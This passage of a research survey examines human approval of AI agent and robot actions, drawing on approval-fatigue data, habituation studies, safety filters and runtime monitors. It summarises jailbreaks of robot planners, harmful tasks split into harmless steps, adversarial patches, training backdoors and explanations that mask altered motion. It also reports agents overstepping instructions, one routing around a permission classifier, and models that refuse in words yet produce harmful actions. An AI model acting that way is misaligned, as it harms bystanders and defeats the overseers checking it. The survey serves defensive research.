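A robot should not need approval every time it grasps a cup, because grasps are too frequent and too hard for a person to judge. It still makes sense for the robot to ask a selective question, like KnowNo's, when there are two cups and the instruction fits both. If the cup holds boiling water and a child is waiting for it, the handover itself should require approval, since the owner can see the steam and the child.

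Helix 02 would issue 5,000 balance commands during a five-second review, so a person can approve only the walk, its route and its load before the robot takes a step.

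## Experiments on repeated approval prompts

The largest measurement of confirmation fatigue, also called approval fatigue, comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer, and for a long time it prompted the developer for permission before most of these actions. The developer's position is much like that of a robot's owner, since both must approve or reject an action a machine has chosen, often while thinking about something else.

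### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company paid through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

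143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same 1,053 commands to the classifier in its "auto mode", a language model that judges each proposed action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This drop is the evidence for fatigue, but it compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not report how it chose when each tester would see that command or how many testers had answered 50 prompts. If careless testers clicked through more prompts, part of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

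Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, since about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have already been in the habit of clicking yes in other software, or they may not have cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care than they would at home.

Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. The testers and the classifier both missed the other 110. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

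### What developers approve in their own projects

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a perfectly attentive reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were fine. Anthropic thinks that most prompts concern safe, routine commands. The planted command is better evidence of carelessness because testers clearly should have refused it. After 50 prompts, they refused it only slightly more often than ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind, as one would expect if they had mostly stopped reading.

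An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate as 93%. That would mean refusals fell from 7% to 3%, but the company doesn't say whether it measured both rates the same way. The fall could also be partly due to better models, which would give users less to refuse.

Many users no longer answer some prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed commands such as running any Python program, which gives the agent almost the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and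 that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

Experienced users might do this because they have learned that the agent is reliable, or because they are tired of the prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. A robot would make this mistake if it stopped asking about the stove because its owner had said yes twenty times.

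*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Because the reports cover only cases where damage occurred, they can't show how often approval prevents it.

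### The gap between plans and prompts

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, 13 times the rate for single permission prompts. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people review plans more critically. That is plausible, since plans appear less often and describe the work in ordinary words.

But plans also need changing more often than commands do. A developer may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong library or because they forgot to mention a requirement. Once they agree on a plan, most commands just carry it out, so there is less to object to. Similarly, a robot's owner might reject "wash the pans, then the glasses" because she wants the glasses washed first, without checking either step for danger.

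The 39% figure therefore doesn't show that people would catch a harmful step in a plan. In He and colleagues' experiment, most participants trusted a plan that never worked. To compare plans and prompts fairly, researchers would need to show the same dangerous step to some people in a plan and to others in a prompt, with the same number of harmless steps around it. Anthropic's usage data don't come from such a test, but they give some support to asking people about plans, because people evidently still use that chance to change what the agent does.

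### How far to trust the company's figures

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the results to justify a new default in which the classifier replaces most approval prompts. It also had commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. Among its business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase).

The classifier did worse on real mistakes than on the planted commands. Anthropic had earlier tested it on 52 cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions during employees' work, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. People had caught at least some of the 52 cases, because those came from sessions in which an employee refused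 the action. Anthropic concedes that the classifier may be a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

In an outside test reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job" when other jobs had similar names, and auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised actions. Ji and colleagues say that this isn't comparable with the 17%, because they put permitted and forbidden targets close together on purpose. More than a third of all the actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without a check, and when the usual command for a job was missing, the agent edited the job list instead. Similarly, a robot that had to ask before using an electronic lock could bypass the check, without meaning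 to evade it, by using a key.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier works better than constant prompts, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the planted commands. He also wants independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

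None of this tests the part of Anthropic's result about people, but two independent experiments did test people. Both found them much better at refusing than Anthropic's result suggests, though under different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven.

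In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a software agent, half of them malicious. Some requests looked harmless on their own. In one, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor, but had built the file from raw invoice data that the user wanted to keep private. With an ordinary approval prompt, people refused 45% of the malicious requests.

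| Experiment | People | Requests for each person | Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | Varied, over 50 for some | 1 | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 | 18 | 7 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 12 | 6 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with consequences | 20 | 12 | 6 | 75.8% |

People refused a much larger share of harmful requests when those requests were common and sessions were short. That fits Helander and Karwan's model, which predicts more misses when faults are rare, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to rarity alone. For example, Yan's prompts described actions in plain language, while Anthropic's testers had to understand a command. Still, a household robot that makes few mistakes would have more in common with Anthropic's setting, so the 60%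 refusal rate among Yan's participants is not a good reason to expect the same from the robot's owner.

### Habituation over days and months

Computer security researchers have studied a similar decline in attention for years. They call it habituation, a weakening response to something a person sees repeatedly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure changes in brain activity. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, then fell further with each repetition.

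Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed 15 people for five days. Each day they lay in a scanner and looked at 260 images for three seconds each, while a camera tracked their eyes. The images included 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed in colour, symbol or movement. Every warning appeared four times a day. The number of places where people rested their eyes on a warning fell 19%, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth.

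People's attention to warnings partly recovered overnight. On average, they made 0.37 more eye fixations on a warning the first time they saw it each day than the last time they saw it the day before. That is about half the typical drop over four showings. Brain activity also recovered overnight at first, but by the fifth day the recovery was no longer significant.

The participants only rated the warnings and made no security decisions, so the scans measured only their attention. For that reason, Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment with permission warnings, which people heeded less and less over three weeks. Habituation to a harmless notification can also make people pay less attention to a security warning they have never seen before, especially if the two look similar. A robot's request to light the stove should therefore look nothing like its question about which cup to use.

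*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code from AI agents over seven months. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Their comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards everyone.

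Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation but can't rule out that reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more. The agents received updates during the period, so their code may have improved, but the data don't measure its quality. A reviewer who has learned where an agent usually goes wrong may also need fewer comments to do the job well. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because of longer queues.

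Hospitals have a related problem called alarm fatigue. Patient monitors often sound when nothing is wrong, for instance because a sensor has come loose, and nurses who hear many false alarms may respond late or miss one that matters. The parallel with approval prompts is limited because a nurse who overlooks an alarm fails to act, whereas a person tired of prompts presses yes and the robot acts. The robot can treat silence as a refusal, but this doesn't protect against careless approval.

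### Remedies

In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts did not block more of the actions that overstepped. For a second group, an automatic reviewer forwarded only ten of the 18 actions, including all seven that overstepped. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the group that had to approve everything. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They faced about 11 prompts each and blocked only 40%.

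The group with rules mostly put off its decisions, choosing "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, its members approved 67% of the actions that overstepped, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Having written rules may have made them feel protected, though Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. The sessions were probably too short to cause fatigue, since people who answered all 18 prompts spent only about 142 seconds on them. Fewer prompts did not make people better at answering each one in this experiment, which did not test what happens after hundreds. *Oversight Has a Capacity* bases its case for fewer requests on a model of a reviewer who tires, not on tests with people.

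Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval prompt. Approval of malicious requests fell from 55% with an ordinary prompt to 24% with one that showed the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps. A robot's prompts could also include this information. For example, "Hand the cup to the child" sounds harmless unless the prompt adds that the robot filled the cup with boiling water two steps earlier.

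Most of the gain came from giving people more information. A plain log with the same facts cut unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the further improvement from the summary might be due to chance. People also took longer to decide with better prompts, with a median of 16 seconds for the ordinary prompt and 33 for the summary. At the slower rate, approving all 61 actions in Figure's dishwasher run would take about 34 minutes.

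**Varied prompts.** In Vance and colleagues' eye-tracking data, changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in attention by about a third within a day and a fifth across days. In their field experiment, people who saw varied warnings still heeded them at a high rate after three weeks. Varying prompts takes little effort, but people will eventually get used to even a brightly coloured prompt if it never matters. Changing the appearance also gives the owner no more information than the plain version did.

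**Forced delay.** In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested security dialogs that temporarily blocked the risky choice and directed people to the information they needed. In one of three experiments, people first got used to a dialog in which a certain field never mattered, and then critical information appeared in that field. Those who saw the blocking versions were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw a normal dialog. For an action that can wait, such as lighting a stove, a robot could require its owner to tap the burner on a picture before the yes button worked. Requiring a step like this for every grasp would make the robot intolerably slow and might lead people to switch the prompts off.

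**Planted test cases.** An approval system could occasionally show a fake dangerous request and, if the person approves it, tell them it was a test. In a similar way, airport security already inserts images of weapons into luggage X-rays. Anthropic's experiment measured attention with a planted command, but each tester got only one, so the experiment couldn't show whether such tests improve attention afterwards.

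Helander and Karwan's model gives a reason to expect some benefit from planted dangerous cases. With the earlier assumptions about stakes and skill, the catch rate rises from 49% when one movement in a thousand is dangerous to 77% when one in a hundred is. Planted cases could make danger seem that frequent if people could not tell them from real ones and took them just as seriously. The robot would have to discard any approval of a fake request, and too many fakes would add to the burden that caused the fatigue.

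Other proposals concern who reviews the actions. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the reviewer should not benefit when the AI's output is approved. Neither work tested these measures. A company with a control room could adopt them, but in a home the person who approves the robot's actions is usually also the person who wants the task done.

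### Would physical danger keep people alert?

All these experiments used software, so applying their results to robots is an inference. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the search company Perplexity, which both sell agents, regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, which gives the inference some support. However, neither company's experience covers machines that can hurt the person approving their actions.

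Physical danger should make people more careful at first, because a robot's owner risks property damage or worse, whereas Anthropic's testers had nothing to lose. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study said they scrutinized actions with serious consequences more closely. In Yan's study, participants who were asked to approve each action also distinguished between actions, letting the assistant phone the airport in 88% of cases but read private messages in only 35%.

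In Helander and Karwan's model, higher stakes have the same effect as more frequent danger. If a person treats a missed danger as 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, instead of ten times, the catch rate when one request in a thousand is dangerous also rises from 49% to 77%. But dangerous requests become rarer as robots improve, and a tenfold drop in their frequency would cancel the gain. An owner who has watched the robot handle glasses safely for months may also stop thinking of the next glass as dangerous. The stakes can influence a person only if the prompt shows them.

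A robot's owner would most likely start out more careful than Anthropic's testers and then become less attentive in much the same way. The speed of the decline would depend on how often the robot asked for approval. A robot that asked before each of its 61 dishwasher actions would reach its fiftieth prompt during the first load. If it asked only before unlocking the front door, for five visitors a day, the fiftieth prompt would come on the tenth day, and the owner would have had nine nights to recover some attention.

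## Attack experiments on robots that act without review

Human review could also protect people against attackers who try to make a robot do harm. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 58 records of attacks on robots and similar machines up to August 2026, 30 of them from that year. In the robot experiments described here, nobody had to approve an action before the robot carried it out, so the attacks' success rates don't measure how many a reviewer would have stopped.

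Liu and colleagues sort attacks by the part of the system that the attacker corrupts first, which also helps predict what a reviewer could notice. An attacker who can only talk to the robot has to change its plan, which a person may be able to read. An attacker who can alter the camera image or the training data may change the motion without changing the plan. One way to do this is with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker plants during training and that appears only after a certain trigger.

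| Where the attack enters | What a reviewer could see before the robot moves | Longest possible review |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | Usually a harmful plan, in words or code | As long as the robot can wait |
| An instruction split into harmless-looking steps | Nothing wrong with any one step, but perhaps with the full list | As long as the robot can wait |
| Text in the room, such as a sign | A plan that doesn't match the owner's request | As long as the robot can wait |
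| The camera image | Often a harmless plan, and sometimes a strange picture in the room | One action chunk or planned path |
| The training data | Often a harmless plan, and sometimes the trigger | One action chunk or planned path |

### Jailbreaks of the planner

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues introduced RoboPAIR, the first algorithm for jailbreaking robots controlled by language models, in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024). It uses a second language model to reword a harmful request for up to ten rounds, until the robot's model gives an answer that the robot could carry out. They tested three systems on seven harmful tasks each, with five attempts per task.

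| System | Attacker's access | Success with a direct request | Success with RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a driving model | Full, including the model's parameters | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | Partial: the planner, but not the control software | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog | Voice commands only | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

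The tasks for the two robots included blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden zone and colliding with a person. On the Go2, one simpler method worked in 34 of 35 attempts and another in 31 of 35, so an attacker had little need for RoboPAIR.

Dolphins only wrote driving plans for video clips, and anyone who read those plans would have seen that they described a crash. The Jackal's planner passed its steps to separate control software, so an approval step between the two could have held the plan for a person to read while the robot stood still. The Go2 ran its model's code immediately, which left no time for review, and a bystander could have stopped it only after it started moving.

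An approval gate on the Go2 would not have been enough by itself. As Robey and colleagues point out, a command to walk forward is harmful only if someone is in the way, so a reviewer would need to see the room as well as the command. The reviewer would also need to be someone other than the person giving the commands. The attacker controlled the Go2 through a phone app, and an approval prompt in the same app would have gone to the attacker. Robey and colleagues also got the Go2's model to switch off its obstacle avoidance, which is a good reason to keep such protections where the model can't change them.

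The models in these tests are now old, and simple checks have since made some jailbreaks less effective. In *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two other jailbreaks, BadRobot and POEX, on planners with an added check for harmful wording. The jailbreaks got past the check less than 55% of the time with open models and less than 40% with closed ones. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* adds that jailbreaks such as RoboPAIR and POEX take a lot of computing and need considerable access to the target model. But an attacker may not need a jailbreak, because the models in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* rarely refused hazardous tasks when they controlled a robot.

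The same survey describes a weakness in which a model refuses a command in words but still produces the harmful actions. A reviewer who read only the reply would think that the robot had declined, so an approval screen has to show the actions themselves.

Review looks more promising when the attacker is not the robot's user, because the user can compare the robot's plan with her request. Liu and colleagues describe attacks in which a robot correctly reads a sign or a screen in the room but wrongly treats the text as an order. If the user asked the robot to empty the dishwasher and its next step is to unlock the front door, she can easily see the mismatch.

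### Harmful tasks made of harmless steps

Approving each step separately gives less protection, because harmless steps can add up to a harmful task. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that a bowl is metal might approve a robot's separate requests to open the microwave, pick up the bowl, put it inside and press start.

Huang and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on a robot arm with a GPT-4o planner. They used 20 harmful instructions, such as striking a person or spilling liquid on a keyboard, and replaced dangerous items with safe ones. For example, they used a toy in place of the person, although the planner's description still called it a person. The attack got 18 of the 20 instructions past the wording check, and the arm carried out 12. The arm's safe mode, which limits speed, acceleration and joint angles, did not prevent these actions.

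The difference between 18 and 12 supports Liu and colleagues' warning that counting every failure to refuse as a successful attack overstates the physical danger. Even 12 may be too high for an ordinary room, because Huang and colleagues gave the planner the objects' coordinates. The planner issued separate commands, such as picking up an object, so the arm could have paused before each one to let a person stop the action, but the test included no such pause.

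It is harder to say whether a reviewer should see single steps or the whole task. In simulation, a check for harmful intent across the whole sequence let through 27% of plainly worded harmful instructions, 60% when the attack split them into steps, and 93% when it also surrounded the crucial step with unrelated harmless ones. Checking the whole sequence therefore helped against simple splitting, but much less once the attacker added unrelated steps. A stricter method that compared the planner's output with formal safety rules still let through 76.5%.

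These checks were automatic. A person who knows the kitchen might do better, especially with a prompt like Hossain and colleagues', which states the combined effect of the steps. In their experiment, the refusal rate was 45% with an ordinary prompt and about 76% with that one. At those rates, the number of tasks that Huang and colleagues' arm completed would fall from 12 to about seven with the ordinary prompt and about three with the other. This is only an illustration, because the two experiments used different tasks and an attacker could adapt to the reviewer.

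Approving the whole task also fails if no single task is harmful by itself. Huang and colleagues note that an attacker can spread the steps over several exchanges. One request might have the robot store the bowl in the microwave, and another, an hour later, might have it start the microwave. A reviewer could catch this only if the approval prompt for the second request mentioned that the bowl was still inside.

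### The same explanation for a different motion

Some VLAs produce a short explanation with their motions that a supervisor can read. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could change the motion without changing the explanation. They made small changes to the camera images of Alpamayo, a driving model. In 52.6% of 154 traffic scenes, the planned path changed from a safe one to one that hit another road user, while the explanation stayed the same word for word. In one example, the text still read "Stop to keep distance to the lead vehicle" while the planned path continued into that vehicle.

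A reviewer who saw only this text would have had no reason to treat the two cases differently. When the attack aimed only to change the motion, it usually changed the explanation too, and 4.55% of scenes had both a new collision and an unchanged explanation. When Feng and colleagues changed only a patch of road in the images, the figure was 35.1%.

The attack is possible because the model derives its text and its motion from the same internal state, and many different states produce the same sentence. To measure how closely the two are linked, Feng and colleagues calculated

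ρ = ‖P d‖ / ‖d‖,

where d is the direction in the internal state that changes the motion most, and P keeps only the part of d that also changes the text. A value of 1 would mean that this direction lies entirely among those that change the text. The average was 0.019 for Alpamayo and 0.053 for InstructVLA, a model for robot arms. Low values are partly to be expected, since P covers only two directions out of thousands and a random direction scored about 0.010 in Alpamayo. Changing the internal state directly gave stronger evidence. A push along d, without the part that affects the text, moved Alpamayo's planned path at least 44 times as far as an equal push along the directions that change the text.

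On the arm model, the attack changed the planned motion in 200 test examples and left the text unchanged in 85% of them. One sentence of about ten words described a chunk of 16 motions, so the text would have given little detail about them even without an attack. Alpamayo's explanations also lacked detail in normal driving. Its most common sentence, about keeping distance to the vehicle ahead, accompanied 245 plans that covered from 10 to 208 metres.

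Other driving models' plans also depend only weakly on the reasoning they write. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that removing the written reasoning slightly improved the planned driving of three models and slightly worsened that of a fourth. Text may affect motion more in a robot such as π0.5, where the owner's request reaches the arms only through a written subtask. Software can compare the text with the motion, but *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) found that this works mainly against crude changes to the text. When set to allow 10% false alarms, the comparison caught every case in which the attacker had replaced one object's name with another's, but only 8.5% to 38% of image disturbances.

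To stop the driving attack, a person would have to inspect the planned path. A path through another car might be easy to spot when drawn over the camera image, but each plan covers only 6.4 seconds, and a car moving at 36 km/h would travel 50 metres during a five-second review. Feng and colleagues tested the attack without a real car and needed full access to the model and its image data. They compared each planned path with recorded traffic, so the results don't show whether a moving car would have corrected itself when new images arrived.

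### Printed patches on physical arms

Attackers without access to a robot's software can still disturb its camera image by placing a printed pattern in the camera's view. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) mounted an 18 cm square patch near a robot arm that ran on the open model OpenVLA. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% when putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% when moving a toy tiger between two bowls, with 50 trials behind each figure.

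Wang and colleagues did not test the physical arm with a harmless picture of the same size, so some of this loss may have come from having an unfamiliar object in view. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) made that comparison in simulation. The robot failed 23.5% of tasks normally, 39.5% with a harmless patch, and 100% with the most effective attack patches.

OpenVLA converts images directly into motion, so there was no plan for a person to approve. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the arm's direction typically changed by 30 to 60 degrees in the first camera frame after the patch appeared. A person watching the arm would have had to intervene between that change and any damage, and the physical test did not measure how long that was. The patch was large and faced the camera, so someone could have found it before the task began, without time pressure. However, an owner who checks the room may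 mistake such a patch for a poster.

Removing the patch may also be enough to end an attack. In a test reported in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a physical arm was supposed to put a slice of bread into a basket. When the researchers put a printed patch in view, the arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed the task when they took the patch away and stopped again when they put it back. A bystander could therefore have ended the attack without touching the controls, but only if they recognised the patch as the cause.

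### Backdoors in the training data

Most attacks on VLAs make the robot fail or stand still. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed in *AttackVLA* that a backdoor can also make a physical arm do a different task chosen by the attacker. They altered a small share of the training examples for π0-fast, a version of π0. When a certain object was in view and the instruction contained a certain phrase, the arm did the attacker's task, such as putting a piece of fried chicken in the bin, in 50% of trials.

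A careful reviewer might have questioned the odd phrase before the robot moved. Once it was moving, the only sign of a problem was a smooth movement towards the wrong object. People in *Mirror Eyes* took 5.5 seconds on average to stop this kind of mistake. That could be fast enough to stop the arm before it reached the chicken, but Li and colleagues don't report how long the arm took to get there.

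Some triggers look normal to a reviewer. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the arm's starting position as the trigger and searched for changes to it that were small enough to escape notice. In tests with five models and five real-world tasks, the attack made robots fail in more than 90% of attempts. A failure could mean missing the target bin or dropping an object on the way. The instruction and the room would look normal, so a supervisor could react only once the arm began to go wrong.

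The attacker must be able to alter the training data and set the arm's position before a task. Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician, who has a legitimate reason to move the joints. People would then have their best chance to review long before the robot acts, when its operator decides whose training data to accept and who may service the arm.

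## Tests of automatic checks that run at robot speed

A person who cannot approve 200 sets of joint targets a second can still decide in advance how fast a robot may move near people, how hard it may grip and which rooms it may enter. Software then applies those limits to every command, using whatever sensor data is available, and must finish each check before the next command is due. Most of the tests described below ran in simulation.

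### How a safety filter works

A safety filter sits between the program that drives the robot and the motors. It handles each command in four steps.

1. It predicts the state that the robot will be in shortly after carrying out the command.
2. It tests this prediction against a safe set, which contains every state that the limits allow.
3. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the command passes unchanged.
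4. If it isn't, the filter alters the command as little as possible, for example by reducing the speed, or replaces it with a safe one such as a stop.

One common way to write the test is a control barrier function, a number h(x) that measures the remaining safety margin in state x. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter passes only commands for which

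dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x),

where α is a positive constant that an engineer chooses in advance. In plain words, the less margin the robot has left, the more slowly it may use up the rest, and at the edge it may use up none.

Suppose a gripper must stay at least 0.2 m from a person's hand. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.2. While the hand is still, the margin shrinks at the gripper's approach speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α · (d − 0.2). If α is 2 per second, the filter would treat a command to approach at 0.5 m/s as follows.

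| Distance to the hand | Highest allowed speed | Command to approach at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.6 m/s | Passes |
| 0.5 m | 0.6 m/s | Passes |
| 0.3 m | 0.2 m/s | Filter cuts it to 0.2 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 m/s | Filter stops the approach |

If the person reaches towards the gripper at 1 m/s, both speeds use up the margin. At a distance of 0.5 m, the gripper would have to back away at 0.4 m/s, which is impossible if a wall is behind it.

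A computer can easily do the arithmetic 1,000 times a second, but measuring the distance is harder. Ma and colleagues found that common robot cameras can lag by more than 100 ms, and a gripper moving at 0.6 m/s travels 6 cm in 100 ms. The 0.2 m limit has to allow for this movement.

The example also assumes that the gripper can change speed instantly. An arm moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25 cm to stop, so it may be 10 cm from the limit and already unable to respect it. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, another standard method, accounts for this by calculating

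V(s) = min{ h(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) },

where f(s, a) is the state that follows state s after command a. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it does everything it can to stay safe from now on. If V(s) is negative, no command can prevent the violation. Both methods can guarantee safety, but only if engineers know how the robot will move and can specify exactly which states count as failures.

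### A filter that accepts limits in words

Engineers usually have to redesign or retrain a filter when the limits change. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter that accepts a limit in words, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". A neural network uses the camera images, the arm's position and the worded limit to estimate how much safety margin a proposed command would leave. The command passes if the estimate is high enough.

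If a command fails the test, the filter can respond in two ways. In the fast mode, it switches to a second network that Tabbara and colleagues trained only to stay safe. In the gentler mode, it draws 200 candidate commands, half of them small variations on the original, and uses the closest one that passes the test.

The simulated arm ran at 20 Hz, which left 50 ms for each command. The fast mode took about 43 ms on a data-centre graphics card, and the network that interprets the images and the sentence used 42 ms of that. The gentler mode took about 220 ms. The simulation paused during that time, but a real arm would have needed four more commands. On a robot with a 200 Hz layer, such as Helix 02, even the fast mode could not check each set of joint targets.

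Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter on 50 scenes per task, with a controller that ignored the limits on purpose.

| Task | Result | No filter | Gentler mode | Fast mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block past obstacles | Collisions | 76% | 46% | 44% |
| | Task success | 100% | 40% | 46% |
| Wiping a table around obstacles | Collisions | 84% | 72% | 66% |
| | Dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 5% |
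| Stacking three blocks | Correct order | 0% | 80% | 86% |
| | Task success | 0% | 52% | 33% |

The fast mode prevented collisions about as well as the gentler one, so the time limit was not the main obstacle to safety. Even with the filter, the arm hit something it should have avoided in nearly half of the block-moving scenes. One cause was the lack of depth information in the camera view, which often left the filter unable to tell whether the arm was touching a bottle or only passing in front of it. A version that received the objects' exact positions from the simulator still collided in 46% of the block-moving scenes, so better vision alone would not be enough. When two obstacles stood close together, for example, the filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other.

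The filter also worked less well with unfamiliar objects. In a separate test that drove the arm straight at the forbidden object, the collision rate rose from 26% with familiar objects to 52% with new ones. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that their filter provides no guarantees, unlike the classical methods.

### Checks before and during an action

Other checks work on whole actions instead of single motor commands. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach called runtime governance, in which a separate software layer holds the robot's permissions and limits. The planner must go through this layer to start any skill, and the layer can allow a request, restrict it, refuse it or refer it to a person. For example, if the planner requests to fetch something from a shared workspace, the layer might allow the grasp at a lower speed and force.

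Once the action starts, software called a runtime monitor watches the robot and can raise an alarm or trigger a response. In the example, it would pause the arm if someone came too close.

In 1,000 simulated trials with a mobile arm, the checks before execution intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Two other designs with similar checks intercepted the same percentage, but they had no monitor, so they detected none of the violations that arose during an action. The full system detected 61.3% of those violations.

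The 96.2% figure has a firmer basis than the 61.3% figure. Qin and colleagues assumed a sensitivity for the monitor in each environment and used it as the monitor's chance of detecting a violation. When they varied this sensitivity from 0 to 1, the detection rate rose from 0% to 96.4%. The test therefore supports having a monitor but gives little idea of how many real violations one would detect.

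The monitor detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, compared with 73.5% of speed violations. It checked for people only when the robot was in its "human-shared" setting, and most trials used other settings. A household robot left in the wrong setting would have the same problem, so a person should check the setting before the robot starts.

These rule checks took about half a microsecond for each request before execution and about a quarter of a microsecond for each monitoring step. However, the simulator supplied the readings directly. A real monitor would first have to detect a person from its sensor data, which takes far longer than comparing two numbers.

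### Laboratory rules that become checks

Many limits are already written down, for example in safety manuals. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate laboratory rules into a form that software can apply. One example is a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, because the mixture releases chlorine gas. The translation has six fields.

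| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

Another program compiles these fields into a monitor. When a command would have the robot pour acid, the monitor checks what the destination holds and blocks the command if it finds sodium hypochlorite. Other rules can modify a command instead of blocking it. The language model is slow, but it finishes before the robot moves, so a chemist could read and correct the six fields without time pressure. This is a much better use of the chemist's time than having them approve every pour.

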